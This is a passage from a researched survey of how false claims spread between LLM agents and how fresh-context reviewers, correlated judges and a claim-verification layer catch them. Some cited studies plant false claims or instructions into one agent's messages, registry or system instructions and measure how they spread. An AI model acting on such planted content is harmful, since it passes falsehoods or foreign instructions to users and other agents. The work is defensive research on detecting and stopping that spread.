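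| Nothing (parallel agents) | The filing | It never receives the error, but it could misread the filing itself |

Stricter separation between agents' contexts doesn't always give more protection. Starting an agent with a fresh context is stricter than giving it the full transcript, but it removes the one document that could expose the mistake.

Filtering starts from the whole history and removes parts of it. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the agent that takes over at a handoff sees the entire conversation by default. A developer can attach an input filter, a function that edits the history before the new agent sees it. OpenAI suggests using it to drop older messages or remove tools. The Inspect toolkit from UK AISI includes a ready-made filter that removes tool calls so that the next agent doesn't get confused about which tools it has.

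Filters like these can make an error harder to catch. Suppose the research agent opened the filing with a tool, and the filter removes both the tool call and its result. The analyst then sees the research agent's sentence giving $480 million but not the filing's figure of $408 million. Any filter that keeps an agent's conclusions and discards its source material has this effect.

A fresh context contains only what the caller chooses to put in it. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes how this works in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit. An ADK agent can call another agent as a tool, sending it a focused prompt and any necessary files but no history. It can also transfer control completely, in which case the new agent receives the full contents of the caller's context by default. The include_contents setting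 can limit this to a newly written prompt.

Starting an agent with a fresh context keeps out everything the sender didn't choose to send. If the research agent generated a guess that an acquisition had raised revenue but left it out of its result, the writing agent doesn't receive that guess and can't turn it into a fact. An error can still enter through the prompt or leave through the result.

Isolation also keeps an agent from mixing up its own jobs. In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 46 office tasks at once. They argue that an agent working on a sales report and an engineering report in one context may confuse the data, and that the mistakes carry into later work. Their system hands complex operations such as research to subagents with separate contexts, which return only structured results. It completed up to 15.2% of the tasks, against 4.3% for the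 same underlying software alone. However, the system also added planning, memory and learning from earlier successes. The learning contributed most, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of isolation.

Structured fields further limit what an agent can pass on. A form with fields for the company, year, revenue and unit leaves no room for stray reasoning or a phrase like "rapid expansion". A program can also check that the revenue is a number, but that check would accept 480 even if the figure were wrong. A form can also make a doubtful claim look more certain. If the research agent would have written "perhaps $480 million, but the scan is hard to read", a numeric field would keep only the 480 unless the form also had a field for uncertainty.

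Passing a reference to a stored file lets the receiving agent check the source. ADK keeps large files outside the context and shows an agent only a name and a short summary. When the agent needs the contents, it loads them with a tool, and ADK removes them after the task. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend passing files instead of retellings. In their example, an evidence file contains source links, measurements, qualifiers and open questions. A summary of the file loses the links, qualifiers and questions, and a summary of that summary keeps only the conclusion. The slides don't measure these losses, but the revenue example follows a similar pattern, since the writer's "rapid expansion" no longer contains any number to check.

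The file has to be the right one, since the research agent's notes would only give the analyst the same $480 million figure. The analyst also has to open the file, and even then the evidence isn't always enough. In Gong and colleagues' study, the receiving agents had the relevant passages in their contexts and still gave up right answers after reading a wrong message.

Automatic summaries carry a similar risk. When an ADK session grows long, a language model can summarize the older events and add the summary to the log, and the system can then remove the originals. If the model wrote $480 million instead of $408 million in the summary, later agents might have no record of the correct figure.

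Running agents in parallel without letting them read each other's output is the strictest arrangement, because no agent can pass an error directly to another. It also exposes some errors. Suppose two agents read the filing separately and each has a 5% chance of misreading the revenue. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. In another 9.5% of cases exactly one is wrong, so the orchestrator receives two different figures, a sign that someone should reopen the filing. With only one agent reading the filing, every misreading would go unnoticed.

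Two agents that use the same model and read the same blurred scan may well make the same mistake. The orchestrator can also put the same false premise into every assignment. Yu and colleagues found that an error in the agents' shared input reduced accuracy far more than an error given to one agent, and running agents in parallel does not prevent shared errors.

Agents that run on separate machines can still share context. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) connected agents deployed as independent services with no shared infrastructure. Users asked follow-up questions that made sense only with the earlier conversation, so the engineers passed the conversation history between the services.

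### Rewriting another agent's words as a report

When some of one agent's history passes to another, the software has to assign it a role. Lin points out that models recognize an assistant role but have no built-in way to tell "Assistant A" from "Assistant B". Lin warns that if a new agent reads a series of assistant messages that another agent wrote, it will "hallucinate that it performed those actions."

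ADK's remedy is role recasting, which Lin calls narrative casting. At a handoff, ADK builds a new context from the receiver's point of view. It can change the role of the earlier assistant messages or add a tag such as "[For context]: Agent B said". It also marks or summarizes other agents' tool calls, so that the receiver can use the results without mistaking the calls for its own. The session log keeps the original messages. In the revenue example, an assistant message reading "Revenue was $480 million" would reach the analyst as "[For context]: the research agent said revenue was $480 million."

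Lin does not report testing whether recasting reduces errors. Changing the role should help more than tagging text that stays under the assistant role, judging by Khullar and colleagues' results on models that rated their own patches.

OpenAI's Agents SDK has an option that combines the earlier turns into one summary message under the assistant role, with wrapper text that the developer can change. This is tidier than a long run of assistant messages, but the receiving agent still gets another agent's claims under its own role, and only the wrapper text shows where they came from.

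Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat a subagent's report as information to judge for itself, and recasting presents the report that way. But recasting adds no evidence to check the report against, so the analyst would still need the filing.

### Sharing nothing and sharing everything

Rodrigues had a planner, a booking agent, and an advisor on weather and restaurants plan a trip, either with no messages between them or with each agent's full output sent to the other two. A change in the scoring reversed the conclusion about which worked better. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport and told it to repeat them in every update. The advisor had weather for the wrong month.

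A judge model compared each output with six facts about the trip and counted how many it contradicted. With agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the average share of contradicted facts rose from 0.289 without sharing to 0.554 with full sharing. An earlier preprint reported a similar rise, from 0.492 to 0.658, and called it contamination.

The judge had instructions to flag any statement that was incompatible with a fact. It would therefore count "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" as an error about the destination, although the agent that wrote it had found the conflict and hadn't adopted the wrong city. Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel 1,832 saved outputs, separating wrong values that an output asserted as its own from those it attributed to another source:

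mention rate = asserted rate + attributed rate

| Haiku agents, travel task | No sharing (25 trials) | Full sharing (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 |
| New judges, all mentions | 0.273 | 0.473 |
| Attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 |
| Asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 |

Full sharing more than doubled the rate of attributed errors, but the rate of asserted errors fell slightly (change −0.021, 95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). Under full sharing, 49 of the 50 planner and advisor outputs attributed the wrong city to someone else, and one gave the correct city. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

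A score can rise this much even when no agent adopts an error. The wrong city affects two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judges scored. If all of those outputs mentioned both wrong values, the mention rate would rise by 2/6 × 5/8, or about 0.208, which is close to the 0.204 that their mentions actually added.

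Sharing also seems to have helped the agent that was wrong. Without messages from the others, the booking agent asserted the wrong city in 96% of its outputs. With full sharing this fell to 80%, and in the other 20% it reported the conflict, which an isolated agent has no opportunity to do. In two other conditions the agents exchanged summaries instead of full outputs, and attributed errors rose by only 0.019 and 0.015 over no sharing. Agents asserted wrong values at rates of 0.120 and 0.110, close to the 0.125 without sharing. Restricting what agents shared therefore mostly removed reports of the conflict and had little effect on how often they stated wrong values as their own.

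The result varied between tests. With agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, 2 of 40 outputs from the planner and the advisor adopted the wrong city. In 40 new trials per condition with Haiku agents, sharing lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 if two Claude judges had to agree on each label, but raised it by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. The benefit was clearest for agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, in 16 trials per condition. Their asserted rate fell from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge and from 0.212 to 0.047 according to another. No person has checked any of these labels, and in the newer trials Claude models judged other Claude models.

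Agents still reported conflicts when Rodrigues removed the original prompts' requests to flag them, so those requests may not fully explain why agents reported so many. A more important reason for caution is that the planner and the advisor knew the right destination from the task, so they could recognize a wrong city. The analyst in the revenue example has only what the research agent tells it. Full sharing would help the analyst if it included the filing. Otherwise, it would just spread the figure to more agents.

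### Separate contexts with a shared registry

Agents with separate contexts may still share other parts of the software, such as the tool registry, the list that connects each tool's name to the program that runs when an agent calls it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which one agent registers a date-formatting tool that writes the year first. A second agent calls the tool by name, expects the month first, and gets its analysis wrong. Neither agent has sent the other a message, and an ordinary log shows only a successful tool call.

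Wang tested a chain of four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini with separate working contexts. The experiment planted unwanted content with the first agent, the planner, and tracked it through 300 runs. In 100 of those runs nothing checked the handoffs:

| | Planner | Executor | Specialist | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs showing the planted content, out of 100 | 40 | 47 | 72 | 75 |

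The planted content appeared in all four agents' outputs in 39 runs, so once the planner's output contained it, it nearly always spread to the other three. In at least 35 other runs, the planner's output looked clean but the final output contained the planted content, so checking only the planner's output would have missed it.

This doesn't prove the registry was responsible, because the content could also have crossed in tool results or in messages between agents, and Wang didn't test the three routes separately. The planted material included preferences and instructions as well as false facts, and the results aren't broken down by type, so they are weak evidence of how often an honest mistake would spread. In the remaining 200 runs, one kind of check at every handoff cut the final rate to 0%, and another cut it to 4%. The more successful check compared outputs with clean references made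 before the planting, which a working team would seldom have.

In a separate test by Wang of isolation within a single agent, running each tool call in a fresh context lowered the share of contaminated answers from 75% to 50%. The test used only four planted items, with 25 runs for each, so the same drop would result if isolation had completely stopped one item and had no effect on the other three.

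Some systems share files on purpose, such as the teams of Claude Code agents described in *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), which coordinate through a "meeting room" and smaller "roundtables" made of ordinary files. Each agent's role is also a file, which any later copy of that agent inherits, so a false statement in it would be part of the new copy's brief from the start. When Xie and colleagues planted their notice in one agent's system instructions, it spread to nearly every agent.

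Long-term memory can bring back an error. ADK can store finished sessions in a searchable memory and, before the model runs, insert passages that seem relevant. An analyst with a fresh context could therefore see the $480 million figure weeks after the team that produced it finished.

### The case for sharing

Isolation can create errors as well as stop them. Yan (2025) argues this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, from experience at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

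Yan argues that copying the original request to both subagents wouldn't be enough, because in real work its meaning also depends on earlier conversation and on what the orchestrator learned from its tools. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces, meaning everything an agent read and did. Even this fails when two agents work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is deciding. For example, the bird and the background might both suit the game but have different visual styles. In 2025, Yan advised using one agent with one continuous context by default, and having another model compress the history for very long tasks.

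The same problem could arise in the note on company results. If two isolated agents each write half, one might use revenue for the company's financial year and the other for the calendar year. Both figures could be correct and properly sourced, so checking each claim against its source would not reveal that the two halves contradict each other.

The next day, Anthropic published an account of its multi-agent research system that seems to support the opposite view. In an internal evaluation, a system with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says the subagents explore different parts of a question in their own context windows and condense what they find for the lead agent.

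The two positions are compatible because the companies had different work in mind. Subagents that search can work separately because reading one document doesn't change another, while subagents that write have to make choices that fit together. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* likewise describes multi-agent systems as less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding. The 90.2% figure measures answer quality, not whether isolation kept errors from spreading. A team of agents probably does more searching than a single agent, which could account for much of the gain.

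Yan (2026) revised the advice ten months later in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that Cognition now runs multi-agent systems successfully, mostly by letting one agent make all the changes while others advise it. Yan still recommends sharing as much context as possible, and when a weaker model consults a stronger one, Cognition sends the stronger model a complete copy of the weaker model's context. The exception is code review, which Yan found works best when the reviewer starts without the coder's context.

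Cognition has also begun to let a managing agent divide large jobs among subagents, and the problems it met were mostly about communication. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed their subagents knew things nobody had told them. Subagents also didn't, by default, pass their discoveries back for the rest of the team. This last problem matters for hallucinations because isolation blocks corrections as well as errors. A subagent checking the company's tax figures might come across revenue of $408 million, use the figure for its own task and never mention it.

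Yan's evidence is experience with one company's products, without controlled comparisons. Even so, Yan identifies a problem that tests with one planted error can't measure, because those tests count the false claims that get through, and incompatible choices aren't false claims.

### Decisions and facts

A team can share its decisions without sharing its transcripts. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a permanent store of decisions, reasons and discoveries, which every agent reads when it starts a session and updates when it finishes. In the paper's example, an agent and an engineer decide how a program should recognize repeated requests, and the agent records the decision and the reason. A later agent can then follow the decision without reading the discussion.

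Such a store suits decisions better than facts. Once a team has decided which year's revenue to use, the entry "use the financial year throughout" is correct because the team agreed on it. Agreement can't make a revenue figure correct, though, and a false entry such as "revenue was $480 million" would reach every agent with the same standing as the team's real decisions.

The evidence favors sending a factual claim with the sender's name and the passage the claim is based on, but without the sender's reasoning. The receiver can then check the claim against the passage. In Li and colleagues' tests, including full reasoning made senders more persuasive whether they were right or wrong, and didn't clearly help receivers tell the difference. None of these studies tested sending the claim, name and passage together without the reasoning.

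Who copies the passage also matters. If the research agent retypes the line from the filing, it may write $480 million again, and the analyst will see a quotation that matches the claim. Software that copies the line directly from the stored filing would put $408 million next to the research agent's $480 million.

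## Does a reviewer with a fresh context find more errors?

A fresh context can also help an agent that reviews finished work. The reviewer hasn't read the conversation that produced the work, so the reasoning in it can't sway the reviewer. In 2023, researchers tried this kind of separation to test whether a language model could catch its own hallucinations.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

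*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which one model, Llama 65B, checks its own answers in four steps. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In one example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model asks where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the final list.

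The researchers compared several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model can read the draft while it answers the questions. In the two-step version, it answers them together in a new context without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own context, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers. A fourth version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft.

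| | Correct entries in lists of people | Correct entries in harder lists | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 56% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 61% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 64% |
| Factored, with comparison | not reported | not reported | 71% |

Hiding the draft helped in all three tests, but in the biographies it added only 3 points, while the explicit comparison added another 8. The model answers each question better in a fresh context, but those answers still have to be compared with the draft to find conflicts.

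Checking also removed some correct material. In the biographies, unsupported facts fell from roughly 7 to 3.5 and supported facts from 9.3 to 8.8. In the lists of people, the two-step version removed about three-quarters of the wrong entries and a third of the right entries.

The wording of the questions mattered too. In the factored version, 22% of entries on the harder lists were correct with open questions such as "Where was Clinton born?", compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question has to state the claim, so it puts part of the draft back into a context meant to exclude it. In some of the paper's examples, ChatGPT agreed with the stated fact whether or not it was true.

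*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-examination to check claims. An examiner model questions the model that made the claim, the examinee, asks follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The method relies on examinees contradicting themselves when their claims are false. One examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but when the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, it answered Hymenaeus.

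With ChatGPT in both roles, a majority vote over three cross-examinations caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, depending on the set of questions. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18% to 36%. Cross-examination was weakest when the examinee's false answers agreed with one another. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and gave the same number under questioning. The analyst in the revenue example would pass a similar examination, because growth from $400 million to $480 million is 20%.

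Both methods depended on what the models already knew. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can confirm a wrong answer when it has no outside data, and combines the method with document retrieval. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains a model to write its own verification question, answer it, answer the original question again, and judge whether the answers agree.

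In *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three agents run on the same model. The first answers a question from a set of documents, and the second turns the claims in that answer into questions. The third answers those questions from the documents alone, without seeing the first agent's answer. Training penalizes any disagreement between the first and third agents. The paper reports a substantial drop in hallucinations for a model with 8 billion parameters. But the reward measures agreement rather than truth, so training doesn't penalize a misreading that both agents share.

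### Four kinds of review and a correction

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song tested whether a fresh session helps a model review a whole piece of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean, split equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each item, 150 in all. One script, for example, credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

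Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an item contains five planted errors, and a reviewer reports four problems, two of which match planted errors. The reviewer's precision is 50% (2 of 4), its recall is 40% (2 of 5), and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer that flags every line would have perfect recall but a poor F1, because its precision would be low.

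| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| The conversation that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| The work and the original prompt, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| The conversation and a first review of the work | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

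Reviewers that saw only the work, in a fresh session, beat all three alternatives only in run 1. A single review in the session that produced the work did better in run 2, and reviewers that saw the original prompt did best in run 3. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and wrongly stated that the ranking held in every run. It based its statistical tests on run 1 alone.

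Song also found that the script that wrote the result files for the third run of single same-session reviews already contained 92% of that run's findings word for word, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The corrected version leaves out this run, which had an F1 of only 19.4%. With the run included, the fresh session would be significantly better than every alternative. Without it, the fresh session is significantly better only than a second review in the same session. The experiment therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it doesn't establish that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

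The language of the reviews complicates even that narrower result. According to *Cross-Context Review*, the model reviewed in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones. English may have helped it reason, but the scoring program looked for words from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored English reviews too low. The follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reports instead that in run 1, 20 of the 30 reviews of the work alone were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

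Reviews found only 22% to 28% of the planted errors, depending on the condition, so a typical review found one or two of the five. Factual errors were easier to find, but the fresh session still caught only 48% of them, compared with 50% for a single same-session review. The scoring was rough because it counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms and could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

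Song's own manuscript shows that a reviewer with a fresh context can miss a whole class of errors. One new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but it didn't check whether the cited authors were real. A later session that focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

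How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose there are 100 errors and each reviewer misses 30% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 70% of the 30 errors the first missed, and only 9 get through, but if both miss the same errors, all 30 get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

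share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. For two reviewers that each miss 30% of errors, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.39 | 17% |
| 1 | 30% |

The two middle rows use measured correlations. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge the same claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 in a panel of nine models. The value of such a panel is roughly:

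independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.391), which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

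Choosing models from different developers may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both classifiers labeled true was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, that share was higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

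The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each miss rate to 20% reduces that share to 9.8%. The two goals can conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

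### Another model as the reviewer

Song's follow-up gave the same 30 items to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. When the reviewers saw only the work, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0%, Claude 28.6% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of the other models differed significantly from Claude.

Combining reviewers made a bigger difference. In run 1, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%). But the two models' misses overlapped more than they would have if they were independent. Claude alone missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 alone missed 86, so about 54 errors would have been missed by both if the misses were independent, compared with the actual 65.

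The gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being a different one. On the 29 items with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

A different model can also raise false alarms because its knowledge is different. By Song's rough count, 9% of the other models' false alarms had this cause, and in most of those the model said that a feature or tool didn't exist when it did. If the author acts on such a report, the review introduces an error.

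Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit from changing models. They tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and measured:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers its reviewer accepts are right, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the reviewer came from another model family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

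This seems to conflict with the finding that changing model families barely reduces shared errors. But Gorbett and colleagues compared two models judging claims that neither had written, whereas Lu and colleagues' reviewers judged another model's solutions. A model that has made a mistake may be especially likely to repeat it when checking its own work. If so, having a reviewer that differs from the author would matter more than having two reviewers that differ from each other.

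In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers in a fresh context without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

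When the models worked on the question again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the error, or made one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. This seriously limits the factored approach, because a model that misreads an image in one context will often misread it in the next.

Jin and colleagues asked the model a narrower question. Their method finds a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then has the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. It accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the answer. The results may not carry over to stronger models or to text. Khullar and colleagues, for example, found that a model judged its own code patches almost perfectly when it saw them in a new context.

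How easily a reviewer finds errors also depends on the strength of the model that wrote the work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in work by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 had more trouble finding Gemini's errors than its own.

### Preference for one's own text

A reviewer may also be lenient because it favors text like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names had little effect on the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names.

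In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a common list. When the sets weren't labeled as their own or another model's, the models no longer preferred their own choices. This suggests that self-preference comes largely from how a text is written. If so, a fresh context would not remove it, because the reviewer still reads the same text.

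Separately, models gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, regardless of their true source. Khullar and colleagues found only small effects from stated authorship, perhaps because their models were rating code, whereas story requirements have no right answer. Where the effect occurs, telling a reviewer that the work came from another agent would make it stricter about both good and bad work.

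### What the reviewer can look up

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author can still contribute something new. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, attributes the benefit partly to focus and partly to evidence. The reviewer can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on the claims where they differ, and look those claims up in the source. The author had the same tools but may have had no reason to check those claims.

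In the revenue example, an editor that could open the filing would therefore be more likely to catch the error than one that saw only the draft and the analyst's notes, even if the first ran on the same model as the research agent and the second ran on a different one.

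## How can a receiver check claims before relying on them?

An editor that opens the filing can catch the false revenue figure, but only after the analyst and the writer have used it. A software check at the first handoff could look up the figure before the analyst reads it. Xie and colleagues built this kind of check as a software layer that intercepts every message between agents. A developer can add it to an existing team because each agent still reads messages from the same agents as before.

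The layer treats every new claim as unverified, whichever agent sent it. It relies only on claims it has already confirmed and on evidence from verification tools the developer chose. For each claim, it records the source, the time, and links to claims that support or contradict it.

### A verdict on each claim

The layer handles each message in six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into atomic claims.
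2. A much smaller model, trained to recognize logical relations between sentences, compares each claim with the confirmed ones. A claim that follows from them is green, a claim that contradicts them is red, and any other claim is yellow. Green claims join the confirmed record.
3. The developer's chosen mode decides which yellow claims to look up. The cheapest mode looks up none of them. The balanced mode looks up those from agents that combine, summarize or decide, since many other agents depend on them. The strict mode looks up all of them.
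4. For each lookup, the layer retrieves evidence and a language model judges the claim against it. The claim turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle it.
5. If any claim is red, the layer holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the rejected claims, the evidence against them and a request to rewrite. If none is red, the message goes through, with a warning label on each yellow claim.
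6. After a fixed number of attempts, the layer drops any claims that are still red and sends the rest. Claims that are still yellow get a high-risk label and stay out of the confirmed record.

The same program can replay old message logs to find out where a false claim entered and which agents passed it on.

### The revenue figure, with and without the filing

Suppose the research agent's message gives revenue of $480 million for this year and $400 million for last year, and the layer hasn't confirmed anything yet. The layer splits the message into two claims and marks both yellow because it has nothing to compare them with.

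If the layer can search the filing and runs in strict mode, it looks up both claims. The filing supports last year's $400 million but gives $408 million for this year, so the layer marks the $480 million claim red. It returns the message to the research agent with the relevant line of the filing. The research agent corrects the figure, the new claim passes the lookup, and the analyst calculates growth of 2%. If the research agent kept repeating $480 million, the layer would eventually drop the claim. The analyst would then have only last year's figure and couldn't calculate growth, which is safer than calculating it wrongly.

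The two lighter modes would miss this error even with the filing available. The lightest mode never looks anything up, and the balanced mode would skip the research agent because that agent doesn't combine, summarize or decide anything for the others. Either mode would catch the error if the developer had already put the filing's figures in the confirmed record, because $480 million would contradict $408 million at the first comparison.

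Without the filing, even the strict mode can't confirm or refute the $480 million claim, so the claim stays yellow and reaches the analyst with a warning label. If the analyst uses it anyway and reports growth of 20%, a program that repeats the division will also get 20%, but this confirms only the arithmetic. If the layer counted the growth rate as verified, it would add a false claim to the confirmed record. The growth rate should therefore stay yellow as long as the revenue figure does.

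A stricter rule could block every yellow claim. It would stop the incorrect $480 million figure, but without the filing to check against, it would also stop a correct figure of $408 million.

### Clean results and usable results

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in three toolkits: MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (a group chat) and LangGraph (a hub with workers). The tasks were data analysis, multi-step mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They planted one false claim in each run and checked whether it corrupted the final result. In a third of the runs they stated the claim plainly, and in the rest they disguised it to seem more credible. They tested each method below in 1,080 runs.

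| Method | Results free of the planted claim | Results both free of it and usable | Average tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection (each agent reviews its message before sending it) | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Layer, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail (a guard that blocks whole messages) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
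| Control-flow guard (checks which agent may act next) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

A safe completion is a result that is usable and free of the planted claim. A team that produces nothing would score 100% in the first column, so that column means little without the next one. AGrail replaces any message it judges unsafe with a placeholder, which removes the sender's useful work along with the false claim. In AutoGen, when the claim was stated plainly, all of AGrail's results were free of it, but only 8% were usable. The layer instead sends the message back with the claims to fix, so the team can usually finish.

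The mode that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. The strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens and improved each measure by only five more percentage points. Because the first mode looks nothing up, its success must come from comparisons with confirmed claims, from the warning labels, or from both. The labels may have contributed little, since Gong and colleagues found that calling a message's source unverified hardly changed how often receivers followed the message.

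The token figures cover only safe completions, so they leave out the tokens used in failed runs. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, dividing each figure by the share of safe completions gives the total tokens used per usable result. That total is about 40,000 for self-reflection, 24,000 for the lowest-token mode and 62,000 for the strict mode. Average time also rose, from 92 seconds with self-reflection to 150 in the lowest-token mode and 218 in the strict mode.

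These averages say more about disguised claims than about honest mistakes. Averaging the results for each toolkit separately by type of claim gives:

| Method | Safe completions, plainly stated claim | Safe completions, disguised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 83% | 6% |
| Layer, cheapest mode | 95% | 84% |
| Layer, balanced mode | 96% | 89% |
| Layer, strict mode | 95% | 91% |
| AGrail | 31% | 1% |
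| Control-flow guard | 46% | 2% |

A hallucination is probably closer to a plainly stated claim, although a model can state a hallucination very confidently. In MetaGPT, the layer raised the share of results free of a plainly stated claim from 79% to between 96% and 100%. It had little to prevent in the other two toolkits, where such claims seldom corrupted undefended teams. For these claims, self-reflection also uses fewer tokens per usable result, about 15,000 compared with 21,000 for the layer's most token-efficient mode.

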